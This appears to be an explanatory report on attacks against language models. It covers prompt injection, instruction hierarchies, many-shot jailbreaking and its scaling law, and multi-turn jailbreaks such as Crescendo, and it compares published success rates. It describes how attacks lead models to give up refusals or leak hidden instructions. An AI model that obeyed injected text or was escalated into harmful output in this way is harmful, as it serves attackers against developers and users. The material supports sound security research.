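# Multi-shot jailbreaks, system prompt extraction and retrieval poisoning in language models

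## How a language model application builds its input and how simple attacks work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by reading a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), predicting a likely next token, adding it to the sequence and repeating. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on LLMs. Model developers train them to refuse some requests, and businesses that build products on the models add private instructions. An attack on a language model is an input that defeats those refusals or instructions, or that corrupts the answers other people get. The simplest attack is one cleverly worded message. Three classes of attack go beyond this. Multi-shot jailbreaks overcome refusals with many examples or many turns of conversation, system prompt extraction recovers the private instructions, and retrieval poisoning plants documents that a model later reads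 and repeats as fact.

All of them depend on how an application puts the model's input together, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

### One request to a shop's assistant

Take an invented online shop, Larkfield, which sells kitchen appliances and has a chat assistant on its website. Larkfield did not train the model. It pays an AI company for access to one and wrote some ordinary software around it. A customer who bought a kettle last week has already asked how long the warranty lasts, and now wants to know whether an opened kettle can go back. Larkfield's software gathers four things:

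1. The system prompt, which is the set of instructions that a developer places before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. Larkfield's limits the assistant to orders, deliveries and returns, states which refunds need a human's approval, and tells the assistant to keep all this private.
2. The earlier turns, meaning the warranty question and the assistant's reply. The model does not remember them, so the software sends them again every time.
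3. Retrieved documents. Larkfield keeps its policies, product pages and customer reviews in a searchable collection. A retriever, the component that ranks documents against a question (usually by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning), passes on the top k. Here k is three: the returns policy, the kettle's product page and a customer's review of the kettle. This design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
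4. The new question.

The software then joins everything into one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for developers who use open models, describes this step. A template puts control tokens around each message to mark whether it came from the system, the user or the assistant. It then adds a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there. If a developer forgets that last marker, the model may continue the customer's message instead of answering it. The markers are conventions, and two chat models built from the same base model can use quite different ones.

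The whole sequence has to fit into the context window, which is the most text, measured in tokens, that a model can read at once. A message's label doesn't prove where the message came from. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave, mentions that developers can send "assistant" messages that the assistant never wrote.

Models also pick up patterns from examples in the sequence, with no change to their weights (the numbers that training sets). This is called in-context learning. Suppose Larkfield's system prompt lists five customer messages, each followed by a label such as "delivery" or "refund". The model will usually label a sixth message correctly, although nobody trained it on Larkfield's messages. Developers like in-context learning because writing five examples is much less work than training a model. But models can pick up unwelcome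 patterns the same way, including that of an assistant that never refuses a request.

### Why the model has no hard boundary between instructions and data

A person reading Larkfield's prompt would see that the shop's rules are orders and that the review is just something to consult. A language model can't enforce that difference the way ordinary software can. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the problem with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can fix this completely by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model only predicts the next token, whether the earlier tokens were instructions or data. The post gives the example of a recruiter's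 screening tool that reads a CV in which the applicant has hidden a line telling the tool to approve it.

Sorting the text beforehand doesn't solve this either, because the same words can be data in one setting and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the example of an email that is harmless information in one context but implies an order to share confidential details in another. A filter that removed everything phrased as a command would also remove most of Larkfield's returns policy, which is full of imperatives such as "send photos of any damage".

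Whether control tokens are enough depends partly on how closely models attend to them. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*. They wrapped identical web text in the markers for five different roles and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal signals, which role the model was registering. Because the words were the same every time, the classifier could only learn the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. With correct markers, the classifier gave the reasoning passages an average 85% probability of being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83% with all markers removed and 85% with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The role the model registered therefore depended on the style of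 the text and hardly at all on the markers.

That result comes from one conversation in one model, but Ye and colleagues found similar results in others. They also planted commands in what an AI agent read, in 1,000 attempts to make it leak data. The attempts succeeded 2% of the time where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where it measured the most. This makes it hard to see the markers as a security boundary, at least in the models they tested.

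Some researchers want to build the boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. Ordinary models represent both in the same way. *ASIDE* (2025) proposes giving every token two internal representations, one for when it is part of an instruction and one for when it is data. The resulting models separated instructions from data better, even without special safety training.

### Training a model to obey the right source

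Ordinary models rely on training to prioritize instructions. AI companies decide whose instructions should take precedence and train the model to follow that order, known as the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI ranks its own rules highest, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Text from tools, quoted text and the assistant's own earlier messages have no authority unless someone higher in the hierarchy grants it. (OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own instructions and would call Larkfield's a "developer message". Most researchers would call Larkfield's a system prompt.) For its Claude models, Anthropic similarly distinguishes "principals", such as developers and users, whose instructions carry weight, from third parties, whose interests matter but who have no authority to instruct the model.

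Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule exactly. Start with B₀, the set of all possible replies. Go through the sources from the highest rank to the lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of replies that source i would accept. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if that intersection contains anything, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

If Larkfield's customer asks for an answer in French, the model can comply within the shop's rules, so it should. If the customer asks to see the private instructions, no reply can satisfy both the request and the rules, so the model should follow the rules. The formula describes what the model should do, but no part of the model computes it.

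To teach the behaviour, Guo and colleagues at OpenAI wrote tasks with a high-ranking instruction, a blank for a lower-ranking message and a short program that checks the reply. A second model filled the blank with messages designed to make the model in training fail, and the model in training earned reward for following the high-ranking instruction anyway. Across 16 benchmarks, the share of conflicts that GPT-5-Mini resolved correctly rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so more than one attempt in ten still worked. After training, the model's answers won 66% of comparisons with those of an older OpenAI model, down from 71%.

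A learned habit would be expected to have gaps like this. Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues' *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) found that training sets from OpenAI and NVIDIA had left out one type of conflict, in which two sources give the model different goals, and that adding examples of it improved two smaller models on tasks they had not been trained on. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model can give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

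### Refusals and the simplest attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards body NIST, describes the usual way models learn to refuse harmful requests. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge amount of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers written by people. Next, people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and reinforcement learning pushes the first model towards outputs that score well. If the people prefer a refusal over bomb-making instructions, the model becomes likely to refuse. The model still has the knowledge from pre-training, but the later training changes how likely it is to write it out.

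The baseline attack tries to shift that likelihood back with a single message containing one harmful request in one disguise. The best-known disguise is role play, where the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who has no rules. Models are trained both to follow users' instructions, including requests to play a part, and to refuse harmful requests, and role play makes these conflict. Vassilev and colleagues call this "competing objectives". Their other explanation is "mismatched generalization", where the attacker writes the request in a form, such as a rare language, that the model learned to read in pre-training but rarely saw while learning to refuse.

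### What the attacker wants and what the attacker controls

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goals and capabilities. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, corrupt its output (an integrity violation), obtain private information (a privacy compromise), or use the system for something its owner forbids (misuse). The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's weights, the queries the model receives, or resources the model reads, such as web pages and documents. The attacks on Larkfield's assistant require control of only queries or resources.

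| Attack | What the attacker wants | What the attacker controls | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Output that safety training should have made the model refuse | Their own messages | A customer gets weapon instructions from a kettle shop |
| Direct prompt injection | Behaviour that the developer's instructions rule out | Their own messages | A customer talks the assistant into a refund that needed approval |
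| Indirect prompt injection | Behaviour that neither developer nor user asked for | Something the model will read | A command in a review makes the assistant send shoppers to a fake login page |
| System prompt extraction | The hidden instructions, word for word or in substance | Their own messages | A rival shop learns the refund rules |
| RAG poisoning | A chosen answer to other people's questions | Documents in the searchable collection | A planted review gives a false deadline for returns, and the assistant repeats it |

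The categories overlap, and researchers define them differently. Prompt injection generally means text that a model treats as an instruction even though its source has no authority to give one. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) count all jailbreaks as prompt injection, while Ye and colleagues count only those that imitate a more trusted source. The meaning of "poisoning" also varies. NIST uses "data poisoning" for tampering with training data and classifies poisoning a RAG system's documents as indirect prompt injection.

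A popular way to unify these attacks is to treat each one as a breach of the instruction hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user overriding the system's rules and an injection as tool output overriding the user, and *IH-Benchmark* (2026) fits system prompt extraction into the same scheme. This works well for three of the classes in the table and for injections hidden in documents, but less well for the false returns deadline. The planted review contains no instructions, so a model that ranked every instruction perfectly could still treat its claim as true.

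Attackers also differ in how much of the model they can see. Larkfield's customers have black-box access, so they see only the model's inputs and outputs. Someone who downloads an open model has white-box access, so they also see its weights and internal signals. They can use these to search for attacks that work on the model, and those attacks sometimes work on closed models too.

### How researchers count successes

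The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which a stated test judges the attack to have worked. An attack that works on 5% of independent attempts will work at least once in twenty tries about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so its ASR could be reported as 5% or 64%, depending on whether it is counted per attempt or per request. The "eight in ten" figure from Zoppi Serpa and colleagues is the share of models, not attempts, on which the attack worked at least once. In their test, 296 of 363 models revealed a secret code from their system prompt to an AI agent that a researcher was steering and that could keep trying.

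Testing an attack also requires a judge to decide whether it succeeded, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model. For a secret code, the judge only has to check whether the 16 characters appear in the reply. Whether a reply is harmful is far more debatable, and Guo and colleagues left jailbreaks out of their training tasks because no simple program could grade them objectively. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare published success rates for multi-turn attacks because the studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules.

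With those cautions, the baseline attack now does badly against well-defended models. On a set of 313 harmful requests, Ye and colleagues report success rates of 0 to 4% for six OpenAI models, for both plain requests and standard jailbreaks. The jailbreak figures come from OpenAI's own documentation and cover fixed attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes the attack to suit it, does much better. Ye and colleagues cite work in which human testers reached a 100% success rate against models with nearly perfect benchmark scores.

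### What the three classes add

People use "multi-shot" to mean either many examples in one prompt or many turns of conversation. In this report, "multi-shot jailbreak" covers both, though it is not a standard term. Many-shot jailbreaking fills a single prompt with invented examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. A multi-turn jailbreak runs over several real exchanges, each building on the model's earlier replies.

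Multi-shot jailbreaks have the same goal as the baseline attack but use a longer input. They add either examples, whose effect grows as a power law in their number, or conversation turns, which *SoK* (2026) points out can each look harmless alone. In system prompt extraction, the attacker still talks to the model but tries to obtain the developer's hidden text, so the attack can succeed without any harmful words in the reply. In retrieval poisoning, the attacker is not part of the conversation, and the attack harms the user who asks the question.

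## Many-shot jailbreaking

Many-shot jailbreaking puts a harmful request at the end of a long invented conversation in which the assistant has already helped with many harmful requests. Unlike the baseline attack, it does not disguise the request. A model that would refuse the request if it were sent alone may answer it after these examples. Researchers call each invented exchange a "shot", a term from in-context learning, where a "few-shot" prompt contains a few examples.

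*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) named the attack. Others had already tried the idea with a handful of examples, but the team, led from Anthropic, could try hundreds because context windows had grown. Over the course of 2023, the longest windows went from about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to as many as 10 million.

Writing hundreds of harmful answers by hand would be slow, so the team used a model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse. They shuffled its questions and answers, formatted them as a dialogue and sent everything as a single query. The model under attack can't check whether it ever gave those answers. The basic attack requires developer access to the model (through an API), because sites like ChatGPT don't let users write the assistant's replies.

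### Results on the models of 2023

Anil and colleagues ran three kinds of test, mostly on Anthropic's Claude 2.0. The first used harmful requests in four categories, such as deception and violent or hateful content. The second used yes-or-no questions to see whether the model would claim personality traits like psychopathy. The third used ordinary questions, and the attack succeeded if the model answered with an insult.

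The attack never worked on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256. On the harmful requests, its success rate was still rising at the longest prompts tested, nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough for the attack to work on Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, so the weakness wasn't limited to one company's training. A separate part of the team wrote its own code and ran the attack on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. Against Claude 2.0, the attack outperformed every other jailbreak in that benchmark.

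An attacker who wants dangerous knowledge usually can't write examples that already contain it, so it matters whether examples on other subjects also work. Anil and colleagues tested this with requests about deception. Prompts with only discrimination examples failed, but prompts that mixed examples from every category except deception worked about as well as those with deception examples. The same pattern held for most of the other categories. They suggest that a long and varied enough prompt might work for almost any request.

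Larger models were also easier to attack. Across several model sizes in the Claude 2.0 family, the larger ones needed fewer examples because they learned faster from the prompt. This is awkward for developers, since customers want larger models partly for their ability to learn quickly from examples.

### The scaling law

Success rates are a crude measure when an attack rarely works. A model that gives in once in a million tries and one that gives in once in ten thousand will both probably score 0% on a test of 500 requests. So Anil and colleagues also took particular harmful replies and measured how probable the model found them. They used the negative logarithm of that probability, which is zero for a certain reply and grows as the reply becomes less likely. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

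−E[log P(harmful reply | n examples)] = C n^(−α) + K

- E is the average over requests and over choices of examples.
- P is the probability of the harmful reply, given the examples and the request.
- n is the number of examples.
- C sets the height of the curve. When K is zero, C is the value at one example, so a larger C means that the harmful reply starts out less likely.
- α, the exponent, sets how quickly the curve falls as examples accumulate.
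- K is the floor, the part that no number of examples removes.

When K is zero, the curve is a straight line on log-log axes. Its slope is −α, and C determines where it starts, which is why the team calls C the intercept.

An invented example shows why the difference between C and α matters. K is 0, C is 8 and α is 0.5, and the attack counts as working once the average falls to 1, a typical probability of about 37%. That happens when 8/√n = 1, so n = 64. When K is 0, the number of examples needed to reach any threshold t is (C/t)^(1/α).

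| Invented model | C | α | Chance of the harmful reply after one example | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 0.5 | 1 in 3,000 | 64 |
| C doubled | 16 | 0.5 | 1 in 9 million | 256 |
| α halved | 8 | 0.25 | 1 in 3,000 | 4,096 |

Doubling C makes the model look about 3,000 times safer in a short test, but the attacker only has to write four times as many examples. Halving α doesn't change the short test's result, but the attacker has to write 64 times as many. At 250 tokens per example, the attack needs about 16,000 tokens before either change, 64,000 with C doubled and a million with α halved.

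Real training behaved like the second row. Anil and colleagues tracked the curve through supervised fine-tuning (on example answers) and reinforcement learning (on scored answers), and both raised C without reducing α. They then trained on harmless replies to many-shot attack prompts of up to ten examples and tested with prompts of up to 30. C rose again and α hardly changed. Reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model, with attack prompts of up to ten examples in the mix, gave the same result. K didn't change much in any of these experiments.

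The training still helped. If a model's context window is short, a high enough C may put the attack out of reach, as Anil and colleagues accept. But windows have kept growing, and combining the examples with another jailbreak brought C down again. A lasting fix would have to lower α or raise K. With a K of 2, for instance, the typical probability could never pass 14%, however long the prompt. (Warning texts and other countermeasures that leave the model's weights alone come up under defences.)

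The law describes the probability of particular replies, though, not the attack's success rate. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, measured both on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The negative log-probability fell steadily as examples were added, as the law predicts, while the success rate stayed close to zero at most prompt lengths. They also point out that negative log-probability tends to fall with longer context on any text, so some of the decline may have nothing to do with safety. A threshold of 1 also suits a yes-or-no answer better than a paragraph, because every token adds to the negative log-probability. For longer replies, Anil and colleagues' values were in the hundreds.

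### Why more examples help

Anil and colleagues think the attack is ordinary in-context learning applied to a bad pattern. They also found power laws on six benchmarks unrelated to safety, including trivia and common-sense questions. They then studied a simplified mathematical model of induction heads, the parts of a language model that find an earlier stretch of text resembling the current one and copy what came next. Two different mechanisms in this simplified model produced power laws.

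If they are right, the attack will be hard to remove, because a model that couldn't learn a pattern from harmful answers in its prompt might also fail to learn from Larkfield's five labelled customer messages. But the evidence is indirect. Two processes can produce curves of the same shape through different mechanisms, and the team left testing its proposed mechanisms in real models to later work.

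*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats in-context learning as approximate Bayesian inference. On this view, the model begins with a prior probability for each pattern the text might follow, and every example is evidence for one of them. Suppose safety training puts the odds against the pattern "this assistant answers everything" at a million to one, and each harmful example doubles the odds in its favour. Twenty examples would bring the odds to about even. If further training made the initial odds a thousand times longer, at a billion to one, the attacker would need about thirty examples, only ten more.

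Those odds are invented, but Arora and colleagues tested the idea in controlled experiments with synthetic data. They used fine-tuning to suppress a behaviour and then tried to bring it back with examples. Their formula predicted when the behaviour would return. It fitted the curves about as accurately as existing scaling laws, so a good fit can't show which explanation is right.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a third account in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*. They suggest that the examples act like fine-tuning on harmful data, with an effect that lasts only while the model processes that prompt. They first recorded the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, at the end of a fixed harmful request. They then projected the activations onto two dimensions chosen from separate sets of harmful and harmless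 prompts. With one example before the request, its activations fell among those of the harmful prompts. They moved steadily away with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and with 16 they fell among those of the harmless prompts.

The theory behind this has two parts. Chen and colleagues first take a result from earlier work, that the effect of each token of context on part of the network can be rewritten as a small change to that part's weights. They then write down what real fine-tuning on the N examples would do to the activations Z for a request x:

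ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) Σᵢ ∇Z(x) ∇Lᵢ

Here Lᵢ is the loss on example i, which measures how badly the model predicts the harmful answer; η is the size of the training step; and the gradients (∇) are taken with respect to the model's weights. The equation means that the activations move in the average direction that training on the examples would push them.

Several of these steps are approximations or assumptions. The formula keeps only the first term of a Taylor expansion, so it holds when the step is small and the activations change smoothly. A drift that moves a request from one region to another may not be small. The rewriting in the first part doesn't involve the loss on harmful answers, so treating those weight changes as training steps is an interpretation. The second part defines the new activations as those a training step would produce, so it assumes rather than derives the link between reading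 examples and training on them. The formula also averages over the examples. If the examples are similar and η is fixed, the average stays about the same as N grows, so something else has to explain why 256 examples work better than 16.

Chen and colleagues call the argument both a proof and an interpretation, and "interpretation" is more accurate. The drift is still useful evidence because it shows something inside the model changing step by step before the answer begins, but it would fit the other two explanations just as well. The account also led to a countermeasure, SafeEnd, which adds a single example of a refusal.

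### Length, position and harmful content

All three explanations assume that the harmful examples cause the jailbreak. But a prompt with 256 examples is also very long, and long prompts might weaken refusals whatever they contain. Kim and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the examples from the effect of length. They tested six open models from the Llama and Qwen families, each with 50 clearly harmful requests, in prompts filled to lengths of up to 128,000 tokens.

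The study's clearest evidence that length matters comes from a test that kept the number of examples at 128 and varied their length. Llama-3.1-70B answered 4% of the harmful requests when each example was about 250 tokens long, and 88% when each was about 1,000 tokens long, which filled the context window. Qwen2.5-7B went from 4% to 92%. The other four models stayed at 6% or below at both lengths.

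Kim and colleagues then replaced the harmful examples with harmless questions and answers, essays and even placeholder Latin text. They report that these often worked at least as well as harmful examples, and conclude that context length is the main factor. Their detailed results are more mixed. When examples filled the context window, harmful ones did much better than harmless ones on Llama-3.1-70B (85% against 33%) and somewhat better on Qwen2.5-7B (87% against 71%). Harmless examples did better in short prompts. On Llama-3.1-70B, eight of them gave 90%, against 4% for eight harmful ones.

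Another problem is that every test with harmless filler opened with an instruction telling the model that its rules no longer applied. That instruction is itself a jailbreak, and the filler may have made it more effective. Kim and colleagues also tested harmful examples after a plain, friendly instruction. With 512 examples, the success rate reached 92% on Qwen2.5-7B, 78% on Llama-3.1-70B and 22% on Qwen2.5-14B, and stayed below 5% on the other three models. With 256 examples, it did not exceed 10% on any model. Because the jump came so close to the end of the context window, it looks more like a failure to handle very long inputs than steady learning from examples.

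In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) surrounded the harmful request with harmless, textbook-style passages on related subjects, without using harmful examples or a jailbreak instruction. On HarmBench, the success rate rose from 24% to 59% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 24% to 43% on Qwen2.5-7B and from 23% to 29% on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. It fell slightly on Mistral 7B, from 58% to 55%. Unrelated web code of the same length had much less effect on Llama, so length alone can't explain the increase.

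In prompts of 20,000 tokens, the harmful request succeeded far more often when it came before the harmless text than after it, so Shah and colleagues suggest that applications handling long documents put the user's request last. This effect of position makes it hard to explain many-shot jailbreaking the same way, because the many-shot attack already puts its request last, where harmless text helped least. Shah and colleagues also ran the many-shot attack, which had success rates of 45% on Llama, 23% on Qwen, 13% on Mistral and 50% on Gemini. It beat the harmless text only on Gemini, and on Mistral it did much worse than the request alone. Their judge counted only replies that carried out the harmful request, and a small model can lose track of the task in a long prompt.

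*What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (Dai and Patel, 2026) is the best-controlled test of whether the content of the examples matters. Dai and Patel kept the total number of examples fixed, at anything from 4 to 128, and varied the share with harmful rather than harmless requests. The assistant complied in every example. If only length mattered, or if the model just learned a general habit of complying, the mix should have made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B complied more often as the harmful share rose, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B resisted almost all of the prompts.

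Dai and Patel also added harmless examples while keeping the number of harmful ones fixed. Llama and Gemma complied less often even though the prompts were longer, OLMo showed no clear change, and GPT-OSS complied very slightly more often. In prompts with equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points on Gemma, 19 on Llama and 13 on OLMo.

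The effect of harmless examples seems to depend on how the model was trained. Dai and Patel tested versions of OLMo from different stages of training. Harmless examples made the model more likely to answer harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning alone, but not after further training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This fits the idea that early training does not separate general helpfulness from compliance with harmful requests, though the pattern comes from one model.

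The original reading holds up reasonably well but needs amending. Harmful examples teach models something that harmless text doesn't, at least in models vulnerable to the attack, but very long prompts can also weaken refusals in some models for separate reasons. Dai and Patel's prompts were well short of 128,000 tokens, so their results can't rule out the effect Kim and colleagues saw at the end of the context window.

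The way the examples are presented may matter as much as their content. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) studied a related effect, in which harmful answers on one narrow subject lead a model to misbehave on unrelated questions. Susceptible models misbehaved more when the prompt presented the harmful answers as behaviour to continue than when it presented them as evidence to consult. A content moderator who pastes in a log of abusive chats and asks for a summary is therefore doing something different from a many-shot attacker, even if much of the text is the same.

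### Rates on recent models

In November, He and Li (2026) published the newest figures in *For Research Purpose Only*. They ran the attack with 256 examples to compare it with their own method. They used 80 requests from HarmBench and 50 from AdvBench, another public set, and had two different judges score the AdvBench results.

| Model | AdvBench, GPT-4 as judge | AdvBench, Llama Guard as judge | HarmBench |
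|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 54% | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 64% | 68% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | 0% | 0% | 5% |

The attack barely works on three of these models but works well on the other two. One of those two is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out more than a year after Anthropic's researchers had described the attack and briefed other developers on it. It isn't clear from the figures what the resistant models do differently.

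A 0% in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because no successes in 130 requests is compatible with a true rate of around 2%. Since He and Li used only one number of examples, it is also unclear from their results whether developers have finally reduced α or have only raised C enough to block an attack with 256 examples. Chen and colleagues varied the number on slightly older models and found that success rates on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 kept rising between 32 and 256 examples, though only to 11% and 12%.

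He and Li tried the haystack attack on the same five models, and it averaged between 0.5% and 3%. On Claude Sonnet 4.5 it averaged 1%, against 68.5% for the many-shot attack. This gap appears to strongly support the importance of harmful examples, but prompt length could account for part of it, since the haystack prompts used only about 3,000 tokens and the many-shot prompts on that model used tens of thousands.

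Comparing success rates between studies is even riskier. For the many-shot attack on Llama-3.1-8B, Kim and colleagues found a rate of 0% with a plain instruction and 512 examples, Shah and colleagues found 45%, and Chen and colleagues reported up to 63.5% on HarmBench with far fewer examples. The studies used different requests, examples and judges. Kim and colleagues took their examples from public datasets, and they suspect this matters because the model's developers may have trained it on the same material. Using public examples could also explain why they, unlike Anil and colleagues, found no steady benefit from varied topics.

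The choice of judge can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three open models. For attacks written in rarely used languages, the average success rate was 96.0% when the judge only looked for keywords and 2.7% when another language model scored the answers.

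## Multi-turn jailbreaks

A multi-turn jailbreak spreads the attempt over a real conversation. Because the application sends the whole history with every new message, the model's input looks much like a many-shot prompt, with a series of questions and answers followed by a new question. But the model wrote these answers itself, and the attacker read each one before deciding what to ask next.

A multi-turn attacker can only build on what the model agrees to write, whereas a many-shot attacker can make up the assistant's replies. *Knowledge-Driven Multi-Turn Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) allows only genuine replies in the history of its test conversations, although the attacker may return to an earlier point and continue differently. But multi-turn attacks work in an ordinary chat window, without developer access.

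### The loop

*SoK*, which systematizes research published up to August 2026, describes every multi-turn jailbreak as a loop. In a single conversation, turn t has five steps:

1. σₜ ~ μ(σₜ₋₁, Hₜ₋₁). The attacker updates the strategy σ after looking at the history H.
2. qₜ ~ π(T, Hₜ₋₁, σₜ). The attacker writes the next query q, with the target T in mind.
3. rₜ ~ V(Hₜ₋₁, qₜ). The model under attack, V, reads the history and the query and gives a reply r.
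4. Hₜ = Hₜ₋₁ ∪ {(qₜ, rₜ)}. The query and the reply join the history.
5. sₜ = J(rₜ, T). A judge J scores the reply against the target.

The sign ~ means that queries and replies are sampled, so the same history can lead to different ones. The attack succeeds at the first turn where the score sₜ reaches a threshold τ, and fails if no score does so within N turns. Many-shot jailbreaking uses only one turn, with the whole invented conversation in q₁.

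As a harmless example of the loop, suppose Larkfield runs a weekly quiz. This week's question is which spice the founder put in her first recipe. The answer is nutmeg, and Larkfield uses the system prompt to tell the assistant to keep it secret until Friday. This rule comes from the shop and not from safety training, so breaking it is strictly a direct prompt injection, but the loop is the same. The target T is for the assistant to name the spice. The judge gives scores from 1 to 5, and τ is 5.

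A player first asks how the quiz works, and the assistant explains the rules, which scores 1. The player then asks for the answer outright and the assistant refuses, which also scores 1. Next, the player changes strategy and asks for a hint. The assistant replies that cooks often grate this spice over custard, which scores 3. In the fourth turn, the player asks the assistant to explain its hint. While explaining why the spice goes well with custard, the assistant calls it nutmeg, which scores 5 and ends the loop.

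The last message didn't mention nutmeg or ask for the quiz answer, so a filter that checked only that message would have had no reason to block it. The player also couldn't have written the message in advance, because it referred to a hint the assistant gave during the conversation.

The attacker, or a researcher playing the attacker, runs the judge in this loop. It is separate from any monitor that Larkfield runs, which has access only to data from the shop's systems. A judge can be wrong, and then the loop stops too early or continues after the attack has worked. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), working at Microsoft, describe one such error in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Their judge, GPT-4, sometimes output an acknowledgement that a reply had completed the harmful task but didn't label it a success, on the grounds that doing so would violate its safety rules. They added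 a second judge to check the first one's reasoning.

*MT-JailBench* (2026) divides attacks into similar parts: a strategy, a way of writing messages, a way of refining them, an evaluation function, and a control policy that determines when to retry or start again.

### Four types of attack

*SoK* covers 45 multi-turn methods and sorts them into four types by which part of the loop carries the harmful aim. Most methods belong to more than one type. Two reviewers labelled the methods independently and agreed on 40 of them, then settled the other five.

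| Type | What the attacker works on | In the quiz | Where the aim becomes visible | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating the dialogue | The content of each message | Moving from the rules to a hint to an explanation | One session | 40 |
| Revising the strategy | The plan behind the messages | Switching to hints after a refusal | Usually one session, sometimes one turn | 32 |
| Exploring several branches | Several versions of the conversation | Trying three different second questions and continuing with the best | Related branches seen together | 8 |
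| Splitting the goal across sessions | The goal itself | Asking about the founder in one chat and custard in another | Several linked sessions | 3 |

According to the labels in *SoK*, a defender could recognize the attacker's aim from a single turn in 6 of the 45 methods, but would need the whole session (one continuous conversation) in 28 and would have to connect several sessions or branches in 11.

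These levels describe when the attacker's aim becomes visible, not whether a reply is visibly harmful. A recipe for a dangerous drug is visibly harmful whatever the earlier messages were about, so a filter that checks each reply can still stop an attack whose aim is visible only across a session.

### Escalating the dialogue

In Crescendo, a method Russinovich and colleagues introduced, the attacker starts with a general, innocent question related to the target. In each later message, the attacker asks for a little more and refers back to something the model has just written. The attacker never has to supply harmful text, because the model produces all of it.

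The team first ran the attack by hand on seven models, with ten forbidden tasks and up to four attempts at each. It worked in 69 of the 70 combinations of model and task. In two of those 69, both on Google's Gemini Pro, a filter then caught the finished output.

They also studied why the earlier turns matter, using Llama-2-70B and a mild example. They asked the model for a short history of English swearing, a short history of one swear word, and a paragraph using "it". Since this model's refusals usually began with "I" and its agreements with "Sure", they measured the probability of each opening.

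| Requests sent | Chance that the model agrees to the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First, then second | 99.99% |
| Second, then third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third names the word instead of calling it "it" | Under 1% |

In the last row, the model had the same history and the request meant the same thing, but naming the word outright almost guaranteed a refusal. This suggests that the refusal depended heavily on the wording of the newest message, and that the attacker could avoid the triggering wording by pointing back to the model's own text. However, this is one example on one old model, and the first word of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

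The team then automated Crescendo, using GPT-4 as the attacker. Over ten attempts at each of 50 harmful requests, it succeeded against GPT-4 in 56% of attempts, and at least once on 98% of the requests. The many-shot attack succeeded in 37% of attempts, and at least once on 86% of the requests. The comparison probably overstates Crescendo's advantage, because the team had to rebuild the many-shot attack from its published description, with 100 examples taken from a public dataset.

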